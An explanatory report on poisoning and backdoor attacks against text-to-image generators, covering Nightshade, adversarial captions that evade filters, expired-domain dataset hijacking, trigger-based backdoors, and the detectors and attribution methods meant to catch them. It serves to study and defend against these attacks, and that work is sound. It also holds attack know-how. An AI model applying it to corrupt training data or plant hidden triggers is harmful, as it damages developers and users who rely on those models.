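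When Li and colleagues tried to improve the anatomy in FLUX.1-dev's pictures, the model lost some of its existing quality. They tuned it on pairs of pictures that differed mainly in one body part, which was sound in one picture and malformed in the other. Standard preference tuning cut the anatomical error rate from 41.7% to 29.3%, but it also lowered a general preference score from 10.31 to 9.68, and longer training could lower the score further. When the researchers focused the tuning on the altered body parts and limited how strongly the model could favour one picture over the other, the error rate was 28.9% and the preference score was 10.36.

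Neither experiment counted how often a fine-tuned model forgot a particular object. A forgotten concept would probably come out vague, generic or badly drawn, since nothing in the new data trains the model to replace it with one specific thing. A control model given the same clean update should forget just as much.

### Models that train on their own pictures

Collapse is a slower kind of damage that can happen when developers train each new model on the previous one's pictures. According to Aithal and colleagues, the pictures may all become alike or stop looking realistic. Their own experiments suggest that mode interpolation contributes, because each new model learns from the previous one's in-between samples as if they were real.

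The 25 clusters in their grid had nearly merged into one by the twentieth generation. With the simple shapes, the share of images with a repeated shape started at about 5% and grew exponentially. The researchers could slow the decline by discarding samples from each generation for which the network's estimate of the finished picture kept changing late in denoising. A similar filter for images of hands removed 80% of those with the wrong number of fingers and kept 81% of the good ones.

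These experiments used toy data and handwritten digits, and each new model trained only on the previous model's output. Aithal and colleagues cite other work in which keeping real data in the mix prevented collapse. A single round of training on generated pictures is also less drastic than repeated rounds. In Friedrich and colleagues' study, the training data came from other image generators, and the models still matched it closely, with an FID between 4.6 and 4.9 against that data.

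Collapse takes several generations, whereas implosion can happen in a single training run. People who use only the finished product may not see that difference, because a company might release just one model after several rounds of internal training.

### Which signs could separate poison from ordinary failure

A consistent destination concept looks like the most useful sign of poisoning. A model with one poisoned concept tends to keep drawing the same wrong thing, even when the prompt names only the target, whereas neglect has no fixed destination. This sign could miss real poisoning if artists poisoned the same word towards different destinations, and it could wrongly suggest poisoning if a large batch of bad captions produced a single destination by accident.

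An error that appears suddenly between versions is weaker evidence of poisoning. Poisoned data in an update would cause it, but so could clean fine-tuning, busier compositions or a different sampling method. The timing can show which update to investigate, but not what went wrong in it.

There is good experimental evidence that errors in poisoned models weaken as words become less related to the poisoned concept. Shan and colleagues measured this pattern across about 2,000 concepts. The same measurement is missing for clean models. Fine-tuning also changes how a network responds to words with similar vectors, so forgetting might produce a similar pattern without poisoning.

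Attention maps offer a more direct comparison. In a poisoned model, the map for "bird" outlined a chandelier, whereas when an unpoisoned model neglects a word, that word's map has no patch of strong attention. The evidence from poisoned models is limited to a few examples. No published study seems to have tested how well investigators can use any of these signs to tell poisoned failures from ordinary ones in a mixed set.

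In the table, "tested" means researchers have measured or directly observed the pattern in an experiment. "Inferred" means we inferred from separate experiments that the sign can be used to tell the two causes apart.

| Error | With poison | Without poison | Observation that would tell them apart | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing object | The target turns into another concept, even in a prompt that names nothing else | The model omits or miscounts an object, mostly in prompts with several | The same destination concept keeps returning, and the target word's attention map outlines it | Destination tested in sample pictures and maps in a few examples; comparison with neglect inferred |
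| Wrong colour or other attribute | One phrase brings out a planned feature, such as baldness for "CEO" | An attribute lands on the wrong subject | The feature is far more common than in a control model, even with one subject | Tested against clean models for a few planned features; comparison with faulty binding inferred |
| Wrong style | One style word and its associated artists produce another style | Pictures on many subjects look artificial | Failures centre on one style while unrelated styles still work | Spread to artists' names tested; comparison inferred |
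| Malformed anatomy | Deformed examples of the target appear at low doses of poison | Hands and limbs often fail, at rates that vary with prompts and sampling settings | The fault rate exceeds the control's on the same prompts and settings | Inferred; no published counts of limbs |
| Failures on related words | Damage fades with distance from the target | Forgetting may also affect neighbouring words | The gradient centres on one word and is absent from a control with the same clean update | Gradient tested under poison; its absence without poison inferred |
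| General loss of quality | Pictures become incoherent after one training run with many poisoned concepts | Quality falls after excessive fine-tuning or over generations of training on generated pictures | Sudden onset after one update, while a control with the same clean data stays sound | Tested in laboratory models; sudden onset alone, without a control, is only an inferred sign |
| Unwanted content on certain prompts | An arbitrary trigger produces it | Prompts that ask for such content produce it | A harmless phrase sets it off, and close paraphrases do not | Both patterns tested separately; comparison inferred |

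## Tests for tracing an error to poisoned data

If a generator starts drawing cats when prompted for "dog" after an update, tracing the error to poisoned data requires showing that the pictures are wrong, that false training examples caused the error, and which examples those were. Classifiers and human ratings can show that the pictures are wrong. The other two steps require tests on the training data or the finished model, and researchers designed most of these tests for narrower jobs, such as cleaning a dataset or blocking a suspicious prompt.

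### Filters for suspicious training pairs

Shan and colleagues tried several ways of finding poison samples before training. One was an alignment filter, which compares images with their captions. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it caught 89% of the dirty-label samples but only 47% of Nightshade's. Nightshade's samples are harder to catch because most programs other than the generator's own image encoder still match an altered photograph of a dog to the caption "dog".

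A loss filter runs each image-caption pair through an existing clean generator and removes the pairs with the largest prediction error. A Nightshade sample should have a large error because, for example, the model predicts a dog's latent but the image's latent resembles a cat's. This filter also caught 47% of the poisoned samples. Ordinary web collections contain many odd pictures and bad captions that produce large errors too, so the poison doesn't stand out clearly.

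The researchers also examined gradients, which describe how each example would change the model's weights. They searched for outliers, since poisoned examples should push the weights in an unusual direction. The search caught less than 32% of the poisoned data.

Another test is to count how many captions mention each concept and look for a sudden rise. Shan and colleagues found that normal variation makes this test unreliable. News, fashions and the choice of websites all change how often a word appears, and in a large update, chance alone can hide the poison. If a developer expects 10,000 pictures of a concept, the real number could easily be 200 higher or lower, so an extra 100 would go unnoticed. In a small update with 100 expected pictures, another 100 would double the count, but a popular new film about dragons might also double the number of dragon pictures.

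### Why most flagged pairs are clean

Suppose an update contains 100,000 clean pairs and 100 Nightshade samples. The alignment filter would have this effect:

| | Nightshade samples | Clean pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100 | 100,000 |
| Removed | 47 | 10,000 |
| Left | 53 | 90,000 |

Only about one in 214 removed pairs is poison. The filter also leaves 53 poison samples in the data, and in Shan and colleagues' tests, 50 were enough for the attack to succeed 70 to 80% of the time. The developer would lose a tenth of the clean data, and the model would still mostly fail to draw dogs.

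The Nightshade paper gives the filter's precision, the share of flagged samples that really are poison, as 63%. That seems to contradict the example, but precision depends on how much poison the test data contain:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Here $r$ is the share of poison that the filter catches, $f$ is the share of clean pairs it wrongly flags, and $p$ is the share of poison in the data. With $r = 0.47$ and $f = 0.10$, precision is 63% only if $p$ is about 27%. A test with 1,000 poison samples and 2,760 clean pairs would give that precision, with 470 correct flags and 276 false ones. In the update, $p$ is about 0.1%, so precision falls to 0.5%.

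Manual checking could make the filter usable for dirty-label poison, because a person can see when a cat is captioned as a dog. Checking the roughly 10,000 flagged pairs would take about 28 hours at ten seconds per pair. This becomes impractical at web scale, where a 10% false-alarm rate on 500 million pairs would produce 50 million flags. Manual checking would hardly help with Nightshade, because the person would see a correctly captioned dog.

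These filters therefore provide very weak evidence about any particular picture. A flag can show that a pair is unusual, but it can't show that anyone poisoned it or that it changed the model.

### LightShed and the traces of a known tool

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), which reported weaknesses in Glaze and Nightshade, used these public protection tools to make poisoned examples, then trained a program to recognise how the tools had changed the pixels.

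*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how the detector, LightShed, works. Its main part is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then produces an output from the compressed version. The autoencoder learns to discard the subject of the picture and reconstruct only the alteration, so there should be little to reconstruct if nobody has altered the picture. LightShed then calculates the entropy of the reconstruction, a measure of how varied its values are, and flags the picture if the entropy exceeds a threshold. This works because the alterations have a more regular structure than the pictures that contain them.

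Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged none of the clean ones. The paper's abstract gives the 99.98% figure as the true-positive rate, the share of poisoned images detected, though the project's website calls it "accuracy". At those rates, LightShed would find essentially all 100 poison samples in the same update and remove no clean pairs.

The 100% figure calls for some caution when poison is rare. A detector that makes no mistakes on 1,000 clean pictures, for example, could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.3%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 300 of the 100,000 clean pairs, three times the number of poison samples. Its list would still be far more useful than the alignment filter's.

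Shan and colleagues showed that general tests for bad data miss about half of Nightshade's samples. But LightShed suggests that a developer with access to Nightshade can find nearly all of them by training a program on examples made with the tool.

The detector needs examples of the alteration, though. Foerster and colleagues report that a single model can recognise several protection methods, but a new tool could leave different traces. The detector also can't catch an unaltered photograph of a cat captioned "dog", because the image has no traces to find. A flagged picture might also come from an artist who used Glaze to protect a style without intending to corrupt a base model.

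LightShed can identify altered pictures, but that doesn't show that they caused an error. Knowing how many there are would help establish the cause. If a model draws cats when asked for dogs, five altered dog pictures among 10,000 ordinary ones are an unlikely explanation, while 200 among 1,000 are a plausible one.

### New captions for old pictures

A developer can also replace the captions with new ones written by a program. This should repair dirty-label poison, since a photograph of a cat gets a caption about a cat. It does little against Nightshade because the program usually captions a poisoned image of a dog as "dog", which is the caption the attack depends on. When Shan and colleagues used BLIP to rewrite all the captions, Nightshade's success rate fell by less than 6%.

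Automatic captions have since become normal practice. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, surveyed 13 generators. Since DALL-E 3 in 2023, every model with documentation of its training captions had used a vision-language model to write them. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who trained models on hateful memes, and it includes several of Nightshade's developers.)

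The researchers then showed that an attacker can make the captioning program produce the poison. They altered pictures of one thing so that the program described another. For example, a photograph of a statue might get a caption about a cat. The developer ends up with a mislabelled pair even though the attacker never writes a false caption.

The attack fooled three open captioning programs 71% to 93% of the time, even with a limit on how much each pixel could change. The researchers then trained generators on pictures that had fooled the programs, using 125 samples for each of 25 concepts. CLIP classified 95% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94% from SDXL and 99% from FLUX as something other than the target. Because FLUX uses a transformer for denoising, its result is some of the best evidence that false pairs can also redirect newer designs.

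But the 3,125 poison samples made up a quarter of the training set, so some of the failures could come from general damage like that in implosion. A model trained from scratch on about 500,000 pairs is a better test of a low dose. Its training data included 500 poison samples per concept, about 2.5% of the data in total, and the poisoning had a success rate of 97%.

Altered pictures were often slightly more effective as poison than ordinary mislabelled ones. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, with the same captioning program and dataset, the rates were 95% for altered pictures and 85% for mislabelled ones. Wu and colleagues suspect that the altered pixels increase the network's error and so cause larger changes to its weights. On FLUX, however, the ordinary mislabelled pictures were just as effective.

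### Filters against false automatic captions

Wu and colleagues tested several filters on this attack, with each filter set to remove 5% of the clean data. They used the four concept pairs for which the attack had worked best.

| Filter | Poison removed |
|---|---|
| Caption quality | 1% |
| Image quality | 6% |
| Loss | 45% |
| Alignment | 100% |
| Alignment, against poison designed to pass it | 6% |

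Removing 5% of the pairs at random would also remove about 5% of the poison, so the image-quality filter did hardly better than chance. The same was true of the alignment filter once the attacker had prepared for it.

The score against the basic attack is perfect because the picture clearly shows a statue while the caption says "cat", and an alignment model detects the mismatch. For the last row, the researchers assumed that the attacker knew exactly how the filter worked and could optimise the alterations against it. A developer who kept the filter secret might do better. But a different version of the attack, made to work on unfamiliar captioning programs, also got past the filter 87% of the time, although it wasn't designed to.

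Compressing the pictures as JPEGs before captioning them stopped the basic attack completely, but an attack designed to survive compression fooled the captioning program 89% of the time. A stronger cleaning method cut that attack's success rate to 1.7%, but it also worsened the captions of clean pictures so much that an ordinary quality filter would have discarded more than a quarter of the training set. Cleaning 50,000 pictures took over 26 days on one graphics processor.

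Using several captioning programs helped somewhat. When the system chose among three programs' captions with a lot of randomness, the rate of false captions fell to 38%, but the poisoned model still failed on 60% of pictures. When it always chose the caption that CLIP scored highest, almost every altered picture got a false caption, because the attacker had designed the pictures to get high CLIP scores with false captions.

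The version of the attack for unfamiliar programs worked on 42% of pictures with Microsoft's commercial captioning service and 45% with Google's. An attacker can test pictures on such a service and post only those that work. Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed 82% of the time after training on pictures that had worked on Microsoft's service, and 73% of the time with those that had worked on Google's. Microsoft told the researchers that it judged the work to have no security impact.

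*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) provides outside evidence that captioning programs are easy to mislead. Its attack made BLIP write captions the attacker chose for 94% to 96% of pictures by changing about 1.2% of each picture's area. The attack required full access to BLIP, and Parekh used small test sets and didn't train a generator on the results.

Adversarial captions would also make poisoned data harder to trace. The original web page would show a picture of a statue with an accurate description, or no description at all, and the words "a cat" would exist only in the developer's files. The developer could find the false pair by checking the stored caption, but outsiders usually couldn't.

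### The same prompts before and after an update

Investigators can test a finished model without its training data. The simplest method is to give the old and new versions the same prompts and compare their error rates for each concept.

Results from Wu and colleagues show how large the difference can be, although they didn't set out to test this method. They generated ten pictures for each target concept. The original Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed about 9% of the time. It failed 10% of the time after an update with clean data captioned by several programs, and 95% of the time after the main poisoned update.

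Ten pictures per concept are enough to detect a change that large. If a clean model has a 9% chance of getting each picture wrong, the chance of at least five errors in ten is about one in a thousand. Testing 2,000 concepts would therefore produce about two false alarms, which the developer could rule out by generating more pictures of those concepts. Some concepts are much harder than others, so the developer should compare each concept's score with its earlier one.

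The method works only if the prompts include a damaged concept. Bleed-through makes that more likely because it damages related concepts too, so a tester who never prompts for "dog" could still notice damage to "puppy". In Shan and colleagues' set of about 2,000 concepts, 100 poison samples badly damaged the target and its 18 nearest neighbours. A random tenth of the set would include at least one of those 19 about 86% of the time.

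Comparing versions of a model can show that its outputs have become wrong. To attribute the change to poisoned data, the developer also needs a control model that received the same update without the suspected data. The comparison would probably miss a backdoor, because the test prompts are unlikely to contain its trigger.

### Attention tests for backdoors

Researchers have developed separate tests for backdoors, most of which examine prompts while the model is in use. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the first for text-to-image models. It relies on the cross-attention maps, which normally differ from word to word. But a strong trigger suppresses the other words so that the model draws the attacker's picture, and this makes all the words' maps look alike.

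The simpler of the method's two tests measures how much the maps differ:

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M^{(i)} - \bar{M}\rVert$$

Here $M^{(i)}$ is the map for word $i$ averaged over the generation steps, $\bar{M}$ is the mean of these maps, and $L$ is the number of words. If all the maps were identical, $F$ would be zero. The program flags a prompt when $F$ falls below a threshold. The other test measures in more detail how the maps vary together, and uses a classifier trained on 3,000 normal prompts and 3,000 with triggers. It separated the two groups better than $F$ did.

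To find the trigger, the program splits a flagged prompt in half and generates a picture from each half. The half with the trigger should still produce the attacker's picture, so the program keeps dividing it until only the trigger is left. If neither half reproduces the picture, the program treats the flag as a false alarm.

Wang and colleagues report an F1 score of 88.9% for detecting prompts with triggers and 86.4% for locating the triggers. F1 combines precision with the share of cases found, so it has the same weakness as Nightshade's 63% figure. If both were 88.9% in a test with equal numbers of normal and triggered prompts, the false-alarm rate would be about 11%. Among a million user prompts, 100 of them with triggers, the program would then find about 89 of the triggered prompts and wrongly flag about 111,000 normal ones. Splitting the prompts would remove some false alarms, but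 the researchers consider that too slow to do for every prompt.

A correct detection is evidence that someone tampered with the model, though not necessarily through its data. The researchers tested T2IShield on one attack that changes the text encoder and another that changes the training objective, not on ordinary training with poisoned web pictures.

T2IShield would probably miss Nightshade. In Ding and colleagues' example, the word "bird" had a clear attention map that outlined a chandelier, and nothing suggests that the word suppressed the rest of the prompt, as a trigger would. The test might react to an imploded model, whose maps for different words look alike, but it would then flag nearly every prompt. Implosion is also easy to notice without an attention test.

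It can also miss backdoors planted through Textual Inversion, which Chew et al. (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, found don't make the maps alike. They proposed making small changes to each prompt instead, such as replacing "beautiful car" with "beautiful automobile", which can stop the trigger from working. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this is effective at preventing the backdoor from working but doesn't reliably identify the prompts that contain a trigger. The same paper describes UFID, which makes several variations of a picture and measures how similar they are.

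Rewording the prompt can help distinguish a backdoor from a poisoned concept, because a close paraphrase often avoids a narrow trigger but rarely gets the model to depict a poisoned concept correctly.

The result for Textual Inversion shows why benchmarks for backdoor detectors need many kinds of attack. A benchmark runs each detector on models with known backdoors and counts how many it finds. A detector that scores well on two attacks may still miss a third that works differently, and a model that passes the detector may contain a backdoor that the benchmark didn't include. T2IShield also reads the attention layers of a U-Net, so it may need changes to work on newer generators that use transformers. Benchmarks measure how well detectors work, but they can't show whether a particular model in use was poisoned, or which training pictures were responsible.

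### Attribution to particular pictures

Only data attribution methods try to identify directly which training data produced an output. In principle, one could remove a picture from the training set, retrain the model and see whether the output changes. Repeating this for every picture in a large training set is impossible, so most methods estimate the result.

*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2024) traces a generated picture to its training data by making the model unlearn that picture, then finding which training pictures the model has also forgotten. It limits the change so that the model doesn't forget unrelated concepts. The method worked better when it changed only the parts of cross-attention that process the words. This may help with tracing poisoned data, because false pairs seem to do much of their damage there. To check the results, the researchers removed the pictures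 the method had identified and retrained the model from scratch.

Most such methods need access to the model's gradients or a way to retrain it. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, point out that this limits their use on commercial models, and they propose a method that uses only the data. Nightshade's poisoned images would be hard to trace with any method that relied on visible similarity. If a poisoned model draws a cat when prompted for "dog", the training pictures most similar to the output are ordinary cats, but the poisoned pictures that caused the error look like dogs.

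Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, also write that current methods aren't reliable or robust enough for real-world use. They have an interest in stressing the weaknesses of earlier work because they propose an improvement, but no published test seems to show that any method can pick out a set of Nightshade samples from a large collection.

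Two newer methods estimate effects more relevant to poisoning. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2026) attributes one element of a picture, such as an object or a style, to training data, instead of the whole picture. If a picture shows the wrong animal in the right style, this could separate the data behind the animal from the data behind the style. *GUDA* estimates the effect of removing a whole group of training pictures. It approximates a model that was never trained on the group by briefly training the finished model further.

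A related test, called membership inference, checks only whether a picture was in the training set. *Tracing the Roots* (Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti, 2025) explains that typical versions look for an unusually small training error, because a model should do better on pictures it has trained on. An artist might use such a test to show that a company had trained on their altered pictures of dogs, but that wouldn't prove that those pictures caused the model to draw cats.

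### Attribution decay and sets of poison

In August 2026, MIT researchers Zheng Dai and David Gifford published evidence that many generated pictures can't be attributed to any single piece of training data, however good the method. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes how they removed a training picture's influence without most of the retraining this would otherwise require. They built generators from many small components, trained each on a different part of the data, and switched off the components that had trained on that picture.

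They trained 24 of these generators on datasets ranging from 256 to more than 160,000 pictures. For each generated picture, they removed pieces of the training data one at a time and recorded the largest change that any removal caused. This change shrank as the amount of training data grew, a pattern they call attribution decay. The pattern also appeared when they trained 1,282 separate models as a check, and when they kept the removed share of the data constant.

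A "piece" of training data could be larger than one picture. *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) shows an example from a model trained on public-domain works by 744 artists, where the researchers removed each artist in turn. Dai told Yavuz that with large datasets, no single removal significantly alters the picture. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) reports more broadly that most pictures from models trained on large datasets can't be traced to their training data. The experiments support the narrower claim that removing one piece at a time doesn't significantly change a picture when the dataset is large.

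A set of poisoned samples can cause an error even when each sample has almost no influence. Between 50 and 200 Nightshade samples, each extra one adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the success rate on average, so removing a single sample would almost never change a particular picture. But removing all of them would make the model draw dogs again, since clean models usually draw dogs correctly.

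Even a test on groups can fail if it removes only one group at a time. Suppose two artists each contribute 100 dog pictures altered towards cats. In Shan and colleagues' tests on SDXL, about 96% of the pictures generated for the target concept were wrong with 200 poisoned samples, and about 85% with 100. Removing either artist's work would therefore still leave most dog pictures wrong, so the test might not trace the error to either artist.

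Poison may also be less subject to attribution decay than an artist's ordinary work. A model trained without Picasso's paintings can still learn about cubism from many other pictures, but a model trained without the whole set of false dogs would probably have nothing else in its data from which to learn that "dog" means a cat. This is an inference, because Dai and Gifford's experiments, as MIT describes them, didn't include deliberately poisoned data.

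### Retraining without the suspected pictures

The most convincing test for a developer would combine several of these methods. Comparing versions of the model would identify the damaged concept and the update to investigate. The developer could then search that update's training data for altered pictures and false captions related to the concept, remove all the suspect examples together, and repeat the update from the saved earlier version. If the new model drew dogs again, the removed examples would almost certainly include the cause.

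The developer would also have to do another run with an equally large random group of dog pictures removed, since any improvement could come from chance variation in training or from using less data. Repeating an update costs far less than training from scratch, but someone outside the company can't do either without the data and the earlier model.

Even this test wouldn't prove intent, because removing accidentally mislabelled pictures, such as a shop's photos of dog beds, would also fix the model. Traces of a tool such as Nightshade in the removed pictures would be much better evidence that someone had altered them on purpose.

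## Evidence from generators in public use

Nobody seems to have publicly traced an error in a widely used image generator to poisoned data, even though artists have had Nightshade since January 2024 and have downloaded it millions of times. Poison may rarely reach these models, may have little effect when it does, or may do damage that people outside the companies that build them can't identify.

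### Incident records and researchers' statements

In October 2023, Vitaly Shmatikov, who studies AI security at Cornell University, told MIT Technology Review that researchers hadn't yet seen poisoning attacks on modern models in the wild, but that it "could be just a matter of time". Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, told Tech Monitor that data poisoning was still an academic exercise.

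The sources for some later records do not support reading them as counterexamples. *Artists Use Data Poisoning to Sabotage AI Image Generators* (2023), an entry in the OECD's monitor of news about harm from AI, says in its summary that Nightshade causes generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E to produce incorrect pictures. But seven of the eight articles it lists appear to be Thomson and Angus's article, reposts of it or links to it, and the egg and watermelon in that article were imaginary.

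The monitor classifies the event as a "hazard", meaning that harm is plausible but nobody has reported any. An AI system assigns these labels, and it labelled the original article a hazard, a repost in Stuff an "incident", and a repost in The National Tribune "complementary information". Anyone counting incidents in the monitor could therefore count a hypothetical example about a balloon as a real failure.

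The OECD entry *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes a covert trade in which people insert false data and backdoors into large AI models. It mentions language models and generative AI but doesn't name an image generator or describe an incorrect image.

The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion* page includes complaints that the model's developers used artists' work and Getty's photographs without permission. It also includes a report of private medical photographs in LAION-5B, a web collection of about five billion captioned images. These complaints are about what developers collected, and none involves poisoned data that changed what a model drew.

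### What the absence of a confirmed case can show

Popular generators have probably never had a lasting identity swap on a common word. If a service drew cats for nine out of ten dog prompts, as some laboratory models have, a great many people would notice.

The absence is much weaker evidence about rare concepts. Someone who gets the wrong picture for an obscure mythical animal will probably blame the generator's ordinary failings and try again. In an article that the ADM+S Centre also published, Thomson and Angus suggested that a generator giving such odd results may have been poisoned, but users can't check that without a control model.

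Some services also block the prompts that would reveal damage. Shan told Keegan in 2023 that OpenAI's new model rejected artists' names unless the artist was born before the 20th century or so. If poison had corrupted that model's ability to imitate a living artist's style, users couldn't have discovered it by typing the artist's name.

A company might also find the error before release, go back to an earlier version and never mention it. Shan said companies don't talk much about their countermeasures, so it was unclear whether poisoning worried them. Outsiders usually don't have the training data or the saved models, so a confirmed case would probably have to come from a developer or from a model with public training data.

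In 2023, the lack of cases meant little because Nightshade wasn't available yet. As of late 2026, developers have had more than two and a half years to collect pictures altered with it. I would expect a large effect on common prompts to be visible by now, so the continued lack of cases is modest evidence against such an effect.

### Downloads of Glaze and Nightshade

Ben Zhao, who leads the Chicago project, told VentureBeat that people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. By March 2025, Nightshade had passed two million downloads, according to a Chicago Magazine article that Longreads quotes.

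The larger download figures combine both tools. The University of Chicago, the developers' university, gives its latest figure in *Unmasking AI Music* as more than 13 million downloads in over 160 countries. LightBox Expo's speaker biography, *Ben Y. Zhao*, gives the same total but 170 countries. Neither page dates the count, but it is well above the almost nine million that the University of Cambridge reported earlier.

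Glaze probably accounts for at least half of the total, since University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* put Glaze alone at almost seven million. Glaze isn't designed to corrupt a base model.

A download also isn't a poisoned picture. One artist might download three versions and never alter anything, while another alters hundreds of pictures.

Nightshade's download count is a poor guide to how many poisoned pictures end up in training data, as a made-up calculation shows. Suppose two million downloads led to ten posted pictures each, and one in a thousand of those pictures showed a dragon. That would be 20,000 poisoned dragon pictures, more than the roughly 12,500 that the 2% rule suggests for a model trained from scratch on LAION-Aesthetic. But the published figures also fit a case in which only a tenth of the downloads led to any posted pictures and developers collected a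 tenth of those pictures, which would leave only 200 dragons.

### Buying control of images in a web collection

Artists who post altered pictures have to hope that a developer collects them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker could get pictures into some collections without relying on luck. The publishers of collections such as LAION-400M distribute a list of web addresses and captions, not the pictures. Developers download the pictures later, sometimes years later, and by then some of the domains have expired. Whoever buys an expired domain can choose which pictures developers download from it, and those pictures are still paired with the original captions.

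The researchers estimated that in 2023 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for 60 US dollars, and at least 0.05% for 1,000 dollars. Older collections tended to be more exposed, but new ones were vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than 1,000 dollars, because collecting the data had taken nearly a year.

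To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without sending any poisoned images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They tested such poison on a CLIP model, not an image generator. They replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the data, and trained the model on the result. The attack made the model assign a chosen picture to the wrong class 60% of the time. A similar attack, meant to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter classify a harmless picture as unsafe, worked more than 90% of the time.

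Neither figure estimates how often a generator would draw the wrong object. The attack only had to change how a model classified particular pictures. To turn "dog" into "cat", an attacker has to override what a model learns from all its ordinary dog pictures, which requires control of pictures whose captions mention dogs. If captions on expired domains mention "dragon" as often as those in LAION-Aesthetic do, $60 worth of domains would include about 20 dragon captions, and $1,000 worth about 100. An attacker could get more by choosing domains for their captions, but the paper doesn't report how many captions are available for a typical concept.

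Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used this attack. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now returned different pictures. By comparing the pictures' content, they found one such domain in Conceptual Captions, the collection that Shan and colleagues later used to train their model from scratch. Its new owner returned an advertisement for every picture. They found none in LAION-400M, although about 183 million of its pictures had changed by August 2022.

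This is the most direct search for real-world poisoning, but it covers only one method and ended before Nightshade existed. It also couldn't have detected pictures that artists altered on their own websites, because those domains don't change owners.

A developer can block the attack by checking each downloaded picture against a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that the publisher made when collecting it. Six of the ten datasets have adopted the checks that the researchers recommended. Three datasets that came out after the paper's first version don't provide hashes. A hash check also rejects pictures that someone has only resized or compressed. About 45% of LAION-400M's pictures have changed, so a strict check could remove nearly half of the dataset.

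### The dispute over practical effect

The Nightshade team claims that a small number of consistent poisoned samples can corrupt a concept, because most concepts are rare in the training data. The team also hopes that the risk of poison will make unlicensed data more expensive to use, since opt-out lists and requests not to collect a site's pictures only work if developers respect them.

Under the second claim, Nightshade could succeed without ever causing a model to produce a wrong picture. Shan told Keegan that if companies filter out the altered pictures, "we also win", because they are no longer training on work the artists wanted to withhold. He also expected companies to keep collecting pictures from the web, since models need material from after 2023 to stay current.

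That argument is coherent, but it needs its own evidence, such as a company spending more on filtering or buying more licences because of poisoned pictures. No developer seems to have published figures showing this. Companies also have other reasons to buy licences, particularly copyright lawsuits, so a new licensing deal wouldn't show that Nightshade had worked.

Tramèr told Tech Monitor that future filters and model designs would probably cope with tools like Nightshade. He pointed out that researchers had mostly tested poisoning on small models, and that nobody knew how well it would work on a model as large as Midjourney. Tramèr, who is one of Carlini's co-authors, doesn't dismiss poisoning in general. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini to make* (August 2026) reports that companies filter and review their data, which makes commercial systems harder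 to poison.

Recaptioning hardly weakens Nightshade and general filters miss about half of its samples, but the sceptics have a stronger objection in LightShed. If it works as well at scale as it did in its developers' tests, filtering would be cheap and the cost argument would be much weaker, but artists would still keep their pictures out of training. They would lose that protection too if a model developer could remove the alteration and train on the cleaned picture.

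Licensed data is a stronger defence. According to the ADM+S Centre, Adobe and Getty train some generators only on pictures they own or have licensed, so altered pictures on an artist's website would not reach those models. A contributor could still upload altered pictures to a licensed library, but the company would know which account they came from.

The two sides are closer on the numbers than some headlines suggest. Zhao told MIT Technology Review that an attacker would need thousands of poisoned samples to do real damage to larger models trained on billions of images. In *Poisoning the machine*, he says a model is useless by the time 500 prompts have been poisoned. That fits the laboratory results for SDXL, where poison made up at least a third of the update, but it wasn't measured on any public generator, and a company would find that much poison hard to overlook.

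### The claim that 250 documents are enough

Articles about poisoning often mention a much smaller number. SoylentNews' *In the face of rampant AI, is 'data poisoning' a new form*, an April 2026 repost, says 250 poisoned documents could compromise AI models "of any size", and soon afterwards names Glaze and Nightshade as poisoning tools. A reader could easily conclude that 250 altered pictures would ruin any image generator.

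The finding comes from research on language models, in which planted documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase. Clean text hardly ever contains such a phrase, so adding more clean text does little to counteract the poisoning. By contrast, every ordinary dog picture reinforces the usual meaning of the word "dog".

The 2% rule for image generators trained from scratch also suggests that the number of poisoned samples needed depends on how many training pictures relate to the concept. By that rule, 250 samples would be enough for a concept with 12,500 related pictures, but even a rare word like "alien" has several times that many in LAION-Aesthetic.

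250 poisoned samples would be plenty in an update as small as those in the Nightshade tests. An image backdoor with a rare trigger might also behave more like the language-model attack. Testing that would require planting the same number of poisoned samples in generators trained on very different amounts of data, and no published study seems to have done so.

### Whether the results apply to newer designs

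Many newer generators differ from the models in the Nightshade paper in two ways. They use a transformer for denoising, and they often learn by flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from a picture to pure noise:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert (\epsilon - x_0) - v_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $x_0$ is the picture's latent, $\epsilon$ is the noise, $x_t$ is a mixture of the two, $c$ is the encoded caption and $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction. As in the older method, the best prediction is an average over all pictures that fit both the mixture and the caption, so cat pictures captioned "dog" still shift the prediction towards cats.

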